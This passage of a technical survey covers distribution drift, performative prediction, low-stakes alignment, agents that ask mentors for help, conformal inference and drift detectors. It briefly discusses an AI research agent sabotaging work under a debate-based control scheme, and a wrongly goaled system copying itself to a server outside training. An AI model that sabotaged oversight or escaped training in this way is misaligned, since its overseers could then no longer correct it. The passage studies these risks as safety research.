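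This is zoom-in virtual drift, because monster-free grids were rare in training and became common later. The agents caused this shift themselves by succeeding at the first part of the game, and a 25-step test before launch would have missed the problem. The agents only missed some apples, and the next episode started afresh, so longer training episodes were an adequate fix. In the tree world without regrowth, a longer run only gives the agent time to reach the bare grid, where it learns nothing further.

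### Why retraining can settle on a bad outcome

The standard formal account of drift that a model causes is Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues' *Performative Prediction* (2020). One of their examples is a bank that predicts that a customer is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for the model's loss on an example $Z$. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

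$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model $\theta_{PS}$ meets a different condition:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

The stable model beats every alternative on the data it produced. Retraining on those data therefore returns the same model, and an engineer would see no reason to change it. But the alternatives never produce data of their own, and one of them might have led to a better world.

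Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show how bad this can get. In their example, with illustrative numbers, the model is a single number $\theta$ between −1 and 1, deploying it produces the outcome $z = 0.75\,\theta$, and the loss is $\theta^2/2 - \theta z$. Substituting for $z$ gives a performative risk of $-0.25\,\theta^2$, so the best models are 1 and −1 and the worst is 0.

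Suppose the company starts with $\theta = 1$, one of the best models. The outcome is 0.75 and the loss is −0.25. The model $\theta = 0.75$ would have scored −0.28 on those data, so retraining selects it. But the outcome then moves to 0.56, and the actual loss is −0.14. The next retraining again selects a model that would have scored better on the existing data, but its actual loss is −0.08. Repeated retraining moves $\theta$ towards 0, which is the only stable model and also the worst one.

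Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions, which the example meets. How close depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. With these numbers, the theorem allows a distance of up to 1.5, but no model is further than 1 from the stable one, so the theorem doesn't rule out any model as the optimal one.

Designers should aim for the optimum only if the loss measures what they want. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model forecasts a coin toss, and the forecast itself shifts the coin's bias. If their two parameters are both 0.2, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads for one kind of coin, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and heads comes up 77% of the time. Its forecasts are less well calibrated, but they make the coin more predictable, and the squared error falls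 slightly. Krueger and colleagues' news recommender had the same incentive to make its readers easier to predict. When forecasts shift people's preferences, the stable model may well be the better choice.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data. In the tree world, the outcome depends on the current state too, so a restrained cutter gets a very different result from ten trees than from none. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the next distribution depend on both the current one and the model. They call a distribution and a model a *stable pair* if the model leaves the distribution unchanged and is also the best model for it. By analogy, a bare grid and a greedy cutter form a stable pair in the tree world without regrowth. The grid stays bare whatever the agent does, and every policy scores zero on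 it, so no policy does better than the greedy one.

Brown and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable pair near the optimum if, among other conditions, each model eventually leads to one distribution regardless of the starting state. Without regrowth that condition fails, because restraint preserves whatever is there at the start, whether a forest or a bare grid. With one-in-a-million regrowth, the starting state does stop mattering, but only after about a million steps.

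Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies a related problem and distinguishes two kinds of stability. Local stability weighs each possible improvement by how often the current policy visits that state, while global stability weighs it by how often the alternative policy would. A learner can reach local stability without any assumptions about how the environment responds. But in a chain of states that Mandal constructs, which leads to either permanent reward or permanent zero, a locally stable learner exists even though every policy, or random mixture of policies, misses global stability by a fixed margin. A tree-cutting agent that rarely visits a thriving forest could likewise look fine by the local standard.

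Searching for the optimum directly has its own risk. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking stability only requires examining one model on its own data, but finding the optimum usually requires exploring how the world responds to all the models. In a forest that cannot regrow, trying the greedy policy once would end the exploration.

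### The low-stakes argument

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano nevertheless makes a serious argument that continued training can handle distribution shift. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than retraining takes. When conditions change in such a situation, the system may behave badly for a while, but training on the new data corrects it before the total harm becomes large. A company that retrains a product on its users every few hours would need something like this argument to claim that retraining keeps the product safe.

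The formal version considers $T$ decisions. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and makes aligned decisions from then on. Let $y_t$ be its actual output and $y_t^*$ the output of an aligned system. By definition, $U_t(y_t)$ equals $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$, so the total loss compared with an aligned system splits into one term per decision:

$$U_0(y_0^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\left[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\right]$$

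Let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can change the outcome, and $k$ the number of steps before the system has trained on the latest data. If training works as well as it provably does in simpler settings, the total loss grows no faster than $\rho k\sqrt{T}$, up to a constant. Making the run four times as long then doubles the bound on total loss and halves the bound on average loss per decision.

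The argument works only if $\rho$ is small, which in the tree world depends on how many trees are left. Cutting one of the last two loses the agent at most about three points, because if it behaves well afterwards it can just wait for another to grow. Cutting the last one loses it up to 288,000 points in the main experiment. With $k = 1$ and constants ignored, the bound on the average loss takes a trillion steps to fall below the most the agent could ever earn per step. Without regrowth, cutting the last tree loses all future reward, so $\rho$ increases with the length of the run and the bound never becomes informative. An estimate of the possible loss based on the first nine trees would be wrong in both variants.

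It also requires $k$ to be short compared with the time it takes to do damage. Each copy of the agent updated its policy every 128 steps. Opposite corners of the grid are 18 moves apart, so if no other trees grew, a competent agent could cut the last three in 54 moves or fewer, which is less than the interval between two updates.

It is less clear whether the example meets the third premise, a good objective. Every reward was correct, but Christiano's argument assumes training on $U_t$, which includes all the consequences of a decision. Cutting the last tree earns one point immediately, and an agent that has never seen a bare grid has little basis for estimating the rest of $U_t$. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can calculate $U_t$ exactly, partly because feedback on some decisions takes years, and aims only to do as well as an aligned system would in expectation. At B the agent did worse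 than that, because an aligned system that knew the regrowth rule would have stopped.

Finally, the training algorithm has to keep up with changes in the environment. The $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee holds for convex problems, and training a neural network is not convex, but Christiano expects something similar for networks on heuristic grounds. The main experiment offers some support, because the agent eventually found the sustainable policy. However, the researchers could not get any algorithm to learn their first version of the game, which is a reason for caution.

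This is consistent with Christiano's argument, which explicitly excludes situations where a system can do something irreversible before retraining catches it. Christiano also warns that a low-stakes world can still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people cannot understand what the system is doing. The tree-cutting example adds a practical difficulty, because nobody could have told from the agent's record whether the stakes were low.

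*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to outline how a developer might make the case that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company is safe. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, after which the developer resets the datacentre. Throughout, the developer keeps training the agent on the outcomes of debates between AI systems about whether its actions are correct, to keep its error rate below some limit. For the argument to work, sabotaging the research must take more bad actions than that limit allows in one period.

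The resets prevent errors from accumulating, which is what ruined the tree agent. But Buhl and colleagues note that online training could also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to do harm. Between A and B, for example, the tree agent went from barely being able to reach a tree to being able to clear a forest. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can currently make a strong argument along these lines, and they say that the sketch fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can be disastrous.

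### Did the agent just need more time?

A reader commenting on *More examples of goal misgeneralization* objects that both gridworlds show a lack of capability. The reader argues that the monster agent had no chance to adapt, while the tree agent had that chance and "actually succeeds at the intended goal" after a single mistake. A more sophisticated agent, in this view, might have had the foresight to avoid that mistake.

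The objection has some merit for the main experiment. The agent at B could have left trees standing, which takes no skill, but it may not have been able to work out that a bare grid stays bare. Whether that counts as a wrong goal or as missing knowledge depends on how broadly one defines capability. The agent also learned from its own experience, without anyone rewriting the reward.

But when the trees cannot grow back, more time does not help, because the agent has to cut the last tree to learn what happens afterward, and then it has no trees left to apply the lesson to. The post makes the same point about more capable systems. A system with the wrong goal might take an action that ends its own training, such as running a copy of itself on a server that the training process does not reach.

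Foresight would help, as the commenter says, but it has to come from outside the agent's own history in that forest. The designers could let the agent destroy simulated forests first, or have it ask a mentor when trees become scarce. They could also forbid it to cut the last two trees, which would barely affect the agent at D, since it usually keeps at least six. To write that rule, they would have to know in advance that a bare grid is different from a sparse one.

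## An agent that asks a mentor when a situation is unfamiliar

If an agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations, its designers do not have to list the dangerous ones in advance. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the end of the level rather than to the coin. Help improved the agent's results, but the agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin, and asking at random moments worked at least as well.

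### Seven ways to measure unfamiliarity

Trinh and colleagues trained one agent with the coin always at the far right, and a second agent, the expert, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next move. They compared methods at the same query budget, meaning the share of steps on which the agent asks, rather than penalizing requests for help.

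Five of the measures used the agent's uncertainty about its next move. Its network gives each move a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Depending on the measure, the agent asked when the highest probability was low, when the highest logit was low, when the move it had drawn had a low probability or a low logit, or when the probabilities were spread widely over the moves (high *entropy*). The other two measures used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map ordinary training images into a small sphere and scores a new image by its distance from the centre. One version used the screen and the other used the agent's internal representation of it.

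The experimenters set every threshold from training runs. At the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asked whenever its highest probability was lower than it had been on 80% of training steps. With the five uncertainty measures, a threshold that would have triggered requests on 20% of training steps also triggered them on close to 20% of steps in the new levels. This is a bad sign, because the agent should have asked more often in the new levels if the measures had detected that the moved coin was unfamiliar.

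### Why the agent asked too late

The agent did better with any of the seven measures than with no help, even when it asked rarely, and the five uncertainty measures worked about equally well. But with those five, the agent asked most often at the right-hand wall, where it had expected the level to end, and rarely when it came to the coin. Deep SVDD worked better when it used the internal representation. With it, the agent asked for help throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no connection between those requests and the coin's appearance.

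An agent that asked for help at random did significantly better than agents that used the uncertainty measures and about as well as one that used Deep SVDD. This is probably because some random requests come early, when the expert can still steer the agent to the coin.

To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two controllers on levels with moved coins, which designers usually can't do before launch. A controller that saw the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A controller that saw only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Both controllers did far better than every other method.

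Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation does not capture the coin. That conclusion fits the critic's predictions in Langosco and colleagues' experiment, but it may be slightly too strong, since their agents did better than a blind policy. Either way, an agent can be quite certain about its next move while pursuing the wrong goal.

The conditions in this experiment were close to ideal. The drift was virtual, the mentor could immediately give the right move at any step, and anyone could restart a level after a mistake. A deployed system with a slower mentor would have more trouble.

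A larger follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025), also found that asking at random was hard to beat. It compared 23 methods in 19 environments, and no method came first in more than three. Simple uncertainty measures beat Deep SVDD in ten environments, whereas Deep SVDD did slightly better in the earlier study. But the two studies test somewhat different things. The follow-up's version of CoinRun makes the levels harder instead of moving the coin, so an agent there is more likely to lack a skill than to have the wrong goal. The paper leaves long-running coordination under changing conditions to future work.

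### How much help an agent needs when mistakes are permanent

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that the agent can measure unfamiliarity and work out how often it then has to ask. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees an input $x_t$, which consists of $n$ numbers. It either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Write $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ for the probability that the action avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all the rounds is the product of these probabilities, and the agent's regret is how far its chance falls short of the mentor's:

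$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The agent never observes $\mu_t$, much as a driver finds out whether a manoeuvre caused a crash but not how likely a crash was. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach zero as $T$ grows. They also want the number of questions to grow more slowly than $T$, so that the agent asks less and less often.

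They first prove that this is impossible in general. If the number of questions an agent asks grows more slowly than $T$, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

A version of their construction with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and which one can differ between sections. The wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and has to guess there. It takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

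A positive result therefore needs assumptions, and Plaut and colleagues make three main ones:

- **The mentor** follows a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows and could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The mentor may be imperfect, but the guarantee is only that the agent does nearly as well.
- **Similar situations** allow similar actions. Using the mentor's answer for $x'$ in situation $x$ costs at most $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$ in safety, where $L$ is a constant and $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between the two. They call this *local generalization*.
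- **Inputs** may arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, if the policy class is simple by a strict measure called Littlestone dimension. For classes that are simple only by the looser VC dimension, the inputs must be *$\sigma$-smooth*: no region may receive more than $1/\sigma$ times its share under a fixed baseline distribution.

Smoothness allows the inputs to drift but limits how concentrated they can become on any one kind of situation. With $\sigma = 0.01$, a kind of situation that makes up 0.1% of the baseline can rise to at most 10% of the inputs.

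The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and updates the weights by asking the mentor at random moments. In each round it draws a policy according to the weights and looks up the nearest situation in which the mentor recommended the same action. If that situation is too far away, the agent asks. The random questions limit how many wrong actions the agent takes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be. Write $Q_T$ for the number of questions, $d$ for the dimension of the policy class and $D$ for the largest distance between any two inputs. The bounds are then

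$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = O\!\left(\tfrac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\right),\qquad \mathbb{E}[Q_T] = O\!\left(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\left(\tfrac{d}{\sigma}\log T + D^n\right)\right)$$

The extra risk shrinks towards zero as runs get longer, and the number of questions grows slightly more slowly than the number of rounds.

A useful agent has to get things done as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where the agent's actions determine its next situation, some situations are inescapable and there are no resets. The paper defines regret as the difference between the mentor's total reward and the agent's when each follows its own path from the same start. Some earlier definitions compare the two only in the situations the agent reaches. By that standard, once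 no trees were left and none could regrow, a tree-cutting agent would count as doing as well as possible from then on.

For $\sigma$-smooth inputs, the bounds in the sequel are

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}] = O\!\left(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)\right),\qquad \mathbb{E}[Q_T] = O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}+\mathbb{E}[D^n]\right)\right)$$

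The proof splits the regret into the loss from ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have and the loss from choosing worse actions in the situations the agent meets. A single irreversible mistake can ruin the rest of the run, so the regret can be about $T$ times the total irreversible damage. That damage shrinks as $T$ grows, so the average loss per step still approaches zero.

### Whether asking becomes rare when novelty never ends

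The sequel's bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor falls as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, ignoring constants, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of features needed to describe a situation. The bound falls much more slowly when $n$ is large.

| Features $n$ | Share of steps with a question, at a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
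| 3 | 18% | 100 million |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{202}$ |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large. They suggest giving the agent initial data so that it does not have to learn everything by asking the mentor.

Asking can become rare even if no situation repeats exactly, as long as new situations fall among old ones. If they keep moving outwards, $D$ grows and the bound may stop being useful. Suppose a single feature rises by 0.002 every step and never returns. The theorem sets the distance limit at $T^{-1/(n+1)}$, which is 0.01 for a run of 10,000 steps, so the agent asks about every sixth step. For a run of a million steps, the limit is 0.001, and the agent has to ask at every step. So, at least with this algorithm, the agent keeps asking for as long as situations keep moving outwards.

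Real drift also breaks the guarantee, because the theorems assume a fixed mentor policy. If the right action changes but the situation looks the same, the situation passes the distance check as familiar and the agent acts on an outdated answer. The random questions would eventually reveal the change, but slowly. In the sequel's algorithm, each answer that contradicts a policy divides its weight by $e$, so a policy that 1,000 earlier answers contradicted needs about 1,000 new answers in its favour to catch up. Designers could add the date to the description of each situation so that old answers become distant, but the date keeps increasing, so the agent would never stop asking.

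The distance measure may be the hardest part to supply. Plaut and colleagues compare their requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. In CoinRun, two screens can differ by only the few pixels of a coin and still call for different moves, so if distance were measured in pixels, $L$ would be enormous and the guarantee nearly empty. Distance could instead be measured in the agent's own representation, but the two screens might look the same there.

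### Keeping a threshold up to date

Drift can make the agent's threshold for asking wrong, even if its measure of unfamiliarity is good. Suppose unfamiliarity scores at launch follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent asks its mentor when a score exceeds 1.645, which happens 5% of the time. If a change of lighting raises every score by 1, the agent asks 26% of the time and may overwhelm the mentor. If every score instead falls by 1, it asks only 0.4% of the time. Neither rate shows whether the agent's actions have become better or worse.

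*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) uses feedback to adjust the cutoff in *conformal prediction*, a method in which a system gives a set of plausible answers instead of one. The system scores how badly its predictions missed the true answer in past cases, finds the cutoff that 90% of those scores stayed under, and includes every answer within that cutoff. If old and new cases are interchangeable, the set misses the true answer about 10% of the time. An agent could use the set to decide when to ask a mentor, for example by acting alone if the set contains one move and asking if it contains several.

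Under drift the cases are no longer interchangeable, so Gibbs and Candès replace the fixed miss rate $\alpha$ with a working level $\alpha_t$ that changes after every round:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. Lowering $\alpha_t$ makes the sets larger. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and Gibbs and Candès's step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to 0.0955, and a hit in the next round raises it to 0.096. Nine hits offset one miss, so $\alpha_t$ settles where the sets miss in about one round in ten.

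For a longer run, suppose drift triples the miss rate at every level, so a nominal 10% becomes 30%. On average, the method then recovers as follows.

| Rounds since the shift | Working level $\alpha_t$ | Miss rate, adaptive | Miss rate, fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 30% | 30% |
| 50 | 0.065 | 19% | 30% |
| 100 | 0.048 | 14% | 30% |
| 200 | 0.037 | 11% | 30% |

The adaptive version has about 13 excess misses in total, while the fixed version has 20 in every 100 rounds. With a larger $\gamma$, the adaptive version would recover faster, but its set sizes would fluctuate more.

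Gibbs and Candès prove that over $T$ rounds the average miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma)/(T\gamma)$. With the numbers above this is $181/T$, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 rounds. The result holds for any sequence of data, including real drift. In a test on stock prices, a fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive sets stayed close to 90% coverage. (Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks they show, out of twelve, because the fixed level clearly failed on them. The adaptive method did well on all twelve.)

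*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that this guarantee is weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the stream. The system could miss every example of a rare but important situation and still meet its target. The guarantee also offers little protection against irreversible mistakes. If each miss carried a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a system that missed 100 times in 1,000 rounds would have a 37% chance of avoiding one.

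The update also needs the true answer after every round. Stock prices arrive the next day, but an agent with a mentor learns the right move only when it asks. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the approach to robots that get answers only some of the time, by querying a person whose strategy may change. The answers must also reflect the intended goal. If the scheduling assistant counted a low star rating as a miss, the method would control the rate of low ratings, which could stay at 10% no matter how many users the assistant talked into a restaurant.

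### When the mentor drifts too

In *learning to defer*, a model learns both to make predictions and to hand some cases to an expert. Recent work has started to drop the assumption of an expert whose performance doesn't change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's system uses the expert's recent record to decide whether to defer. On chest X-rays with a simulated tiring radiologist, it scored 0.836 on a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.792 for a system that ignored time.

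Most of the gain came from learning the expert's usual pattern in advance. In an image-classification test, removing all feedback about the expert reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points when the expert followed that pattern. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. But the system receives the expert's results only on cases it hands over, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it may not detect when the expert recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. They also assume that the correct answers do not change, so their method tracks drift in the expert but not in the goal.

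*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows experts to come and go and to change in reliability, while inputs may arrive in any order. The system learns only whether the answer it chose was right. Over $T$ rounds, its regret against the best fixed rule in hindsight grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, or $\sqrt{T}$ under a further condition, so its average regret per round approaches zero. To get this feedback, the system sometimes picks an answer or an expert at random. Random choice is reasonable when a wrong label adds only one point of loss, but not when a single mistake can be irreversible.

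### Treating a written reward as evidence

Doubt about the reward itself can also prompt an agent to ask. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat the reward its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted in the settings they had in mind, and act cautiously elsewhere. In the paper's example, a robot travels to a target and prefers dirt paths to grass. The designer tests it on maps that are 70% dirt and 30% grass and never thinks about lava, but the robot is then deployed on maps with 5% lava.

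Write $w$ for the weights that the true reward gives to features such as grass or lava, $\tilde w$ for the weights the designer wrote, and $\tilde M$ for the training setting. Let $\tilde\phi$ count how often each feature occurs, on average, when the robot follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$. The probability of each possible true reward is then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

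Here $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and $P(w)$ is the robot's initial belief. $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up how well all the rewards the designer could have written would have done in training, judged by $w$. No behaviour in training touches lava, so the weight on lava has no effect on $\tilde\phi$ or $\tilde Z$. The robot therefore learns about grass and dirt from the reward, but nothing about lava.

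Suppose the robot earns 20 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point for each dirt square it crosses. A short route crosses four dirt squares and two lava squares, and a detour crosses twelve dirt squares. The written reward gives lava a weight of 0, but the robot considers weights of 1, 0 and −10 equally likely.

| Weight on lava | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 8 |
| 0, as written | 16 | 8 |
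| −10 | −4 | 8 |
| Average | 10 | 8 |

A robot that takes the reward literally crosses the lava, and so does one that maximizes the average reward over the posterior, even though it accounts for its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among rewards sampled from the posterior, which leads it to take the detour. In their experiments, such robots largely avoided lava, even when they had no lava sensor and received only 50 raw measurements per square. The method did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that sorted the squares into known terrain types. The robot then had to infer a reward, linear in the raw measurements, that explained behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, and also estimate how uncertain that reward was.

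A related test resembles goal misgeneralization more closely. Two sensors agreed about the terrain during training, but on the new maps one sensor classified some squares as the target while the other classified them as grass. The cautious robot went to a square that both sensors classified as the target. A similar planner in CoinRun might look for a coin at the right-hand end, if it had a feature for coins. But CoinRun's reward was already correct, and inverse reward design does not guarantee that a network trained on a correct reward will learn the right goal.

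A drawback of worst-case planning is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will solve this. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea by having the designer choose between possible reward functions, with questions selected to reveal as much as possible about the true one. This approach did substantially better than the original method in new environments.

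If new terrain keeps appearing, the robot will either take more and more detours or need more and more answers from its mentor. It also treats the reward as reliable in settings where the designer tested it. If the owner later sows flowers on the dirt path and the ground still looks like dirt, the robot will drive over them without asking.

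## Drift detectors tested on data streams

The most widely studied drift detectors monitor a model's error rate and raise an alarm when it rises, whereas the agents in the previous section asked for help when a situation looked unfamiliar. The usual experiments supply the correct label after every prediction, and mistakes do no lasting damage, so the results show roughly the best that error-based monitoring can do.

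### Three detectors on one small stream

Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 10 of its first 100 messages. Spammers then change their methods, and from message 101 onwards the filter misclassifies 40 of every 100.

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), introduced one of the simplest detectors, the *Drift Detection Method*, or DDM. After $i$ messages, it calculates the share $p_i$ that the filter got wrong and the standard deviation of that share:

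$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

It also stores $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$, the values from the moment when $p_i + s_i$ was lowest. Once it has processed more than 30 messages, it applies two tests:

- **Warning:** $p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$. DDM starts saving messages.
- **Alarm:** $p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$. The filter is out of date, and a new one learns from the saved messages only.

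If the error falls again before it reaches the alarm level, DDM treats the warning as false and keeps the old filter. In the example, $p_{\min}$ is 0.10 and $s_{\min}$ is 0.03, so the warning level is 0.16 and the alarm level is 0.19.

| Message | Errors so far | $p_i$ | $s_i$ | $p_i + s_i$ | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.130 | Normal |
| 110 | 14 | 0.127 | 0.032 | 0.159 | Normal |
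| 120 | 18 | 0.150 | 0.033 | 0.183 | Warning |
| 130 | 22 | 0.169 | 0.033 | 0.202 | Alarm |

The alarm comes fewer than 30 messages after the change, and the new filter has at most about 20 messages to learn from.

The *Page-Hinkley test* adds up excess errors. Gama (2013) and co-authors define it as follows in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*. Let $x_t$ be 1 if prediction $t$ was wrong and 0 if it was right, and let $\bar{x}_t$ be the average error so far. Then

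$$m_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(x_t - \bar{x}_t - \delta\right), \qquad M_T = \min_{t \le T} m_t$$

and the alarm goes off when $m_T - M_T$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. The tolerance $\delta$ is a rise in error small enough to ignore. While the error rate is steady, $m_T$ sinks by about $\delta$ per message and $M_T$ sinks with it. When errors become more common, $m_T$ climbs away from its minimum. In CapyMOA's *PageHinkley*, a version from a software library for data streams, the default threshold is 50 and the default tolerance is 0.005.

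ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", keeps a window $W$ of recent errors and tries cutting it into an older part $W_0$ and a newer part $W_1$. If the average errors of the two parts differ by more than $\varepsilon$, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. The bound is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4|W|}{q}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{|W_0|} + \frac{1}{|W_1|}$$

where $|W|$ is the number of messages in the window and $q$ sets how readily it cuts. With $q = 0.2$, which Gama's survey gives as the suggested default, ADWIN makes its cut about 84 messages after the change. At that point the two averages differ by 0.30 and the bound has just fallen to the same value. (The survey defines $m$ as the harmonic mean of the two lengths, which is twice as large and would bring the cut forward to message 28 after the change. Hoeffding's inequality, the statistical result behind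 the bound, requires the smaller value.)

The delay also depends on how long the filter ran before the change. The next table applies to evenly spaced errors under the default settings above.

| Detector | Delay after 100 stable messages | Delay after 10,000 stable messages |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | about 25 | about 200 |
| Page-Hinkley | about 475 | about 170 |
| ADWIN | about 85 | about 70 |

DDM slows down because each new error barely changes an average over 10,000 messages. Page-Hinkley is slow on the short record because the average it compares against climbs quickly towards the new error rate, so fewer errors count as excess. ADWIN can discard old data, and a longer record only improves its estimate of the old error rate.

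These settings produce different numbers of false alarms, so the table does not rank the detectors. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten detectors on 16 datasets. ADWIN caught the most drifts but was prone to false alarms, while Page-Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but reacted more slowly. No detector was best on every measure, and most did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift.

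A detector's performance also depends on the model it monitors, because the detector receives only that model's errors. On one stream with gradual drift, Iovine and colleagues scored three detectors on a measure that combines speed, missed drifts and false alarms. DDM came first with 29.6 when it monitored a simple probabilistic classifier, but last with 1.1 when it monitored a decision tree.

### What happens after an alarm

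DDM responds to drift with a *reset*, discarding the model and training a new one on recent data. Gama and colleagues tested this on eight artificial streams and found that it helped flexible models a great deal. On one stream, a neural network's final error rate was 35.1% without detection and 0.2% with it. A perceptron, which can draw only a straight boundary between classes, gained little and did slightly worse on three streams.

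They also tried DDM on two and a half years of Australian electricity prices. To predict the last day, DDM selected only the latest 3,836 of about 45,000 examples for training. The resulting model was wrong 10.4% of the time, compared with 18.7% for one trained on everything. An exhaustive search found no better starting point for the training data, even though it used the last day's answers, which would not be available in a real prediction.

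A gentler response is to limit how many past examples the model trains on, or to give older ones less weight. With a *fixed window*, the model trains on a set number of recent examples, such as the latest 1,000. A *variable window* grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after an alarm. Under *gradual forgetting*, every example stays in memory but counts less as it ages. An example that is $j$ steps old might have weight $e^{-aj}$. With $a = 0.01$, an example from 100 steps ago counts 37% as much as a new one.

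All of these methods assume that recent data are the most relevant. According to Gama's survey, this assumption fails when old conditions return. A filter that forgets last spring's tax-refund scams has to learn them again this spring. Forgetting also treats real and virtual drift alike, removing both answers that have become wrong and answers that are still right but have become rare.

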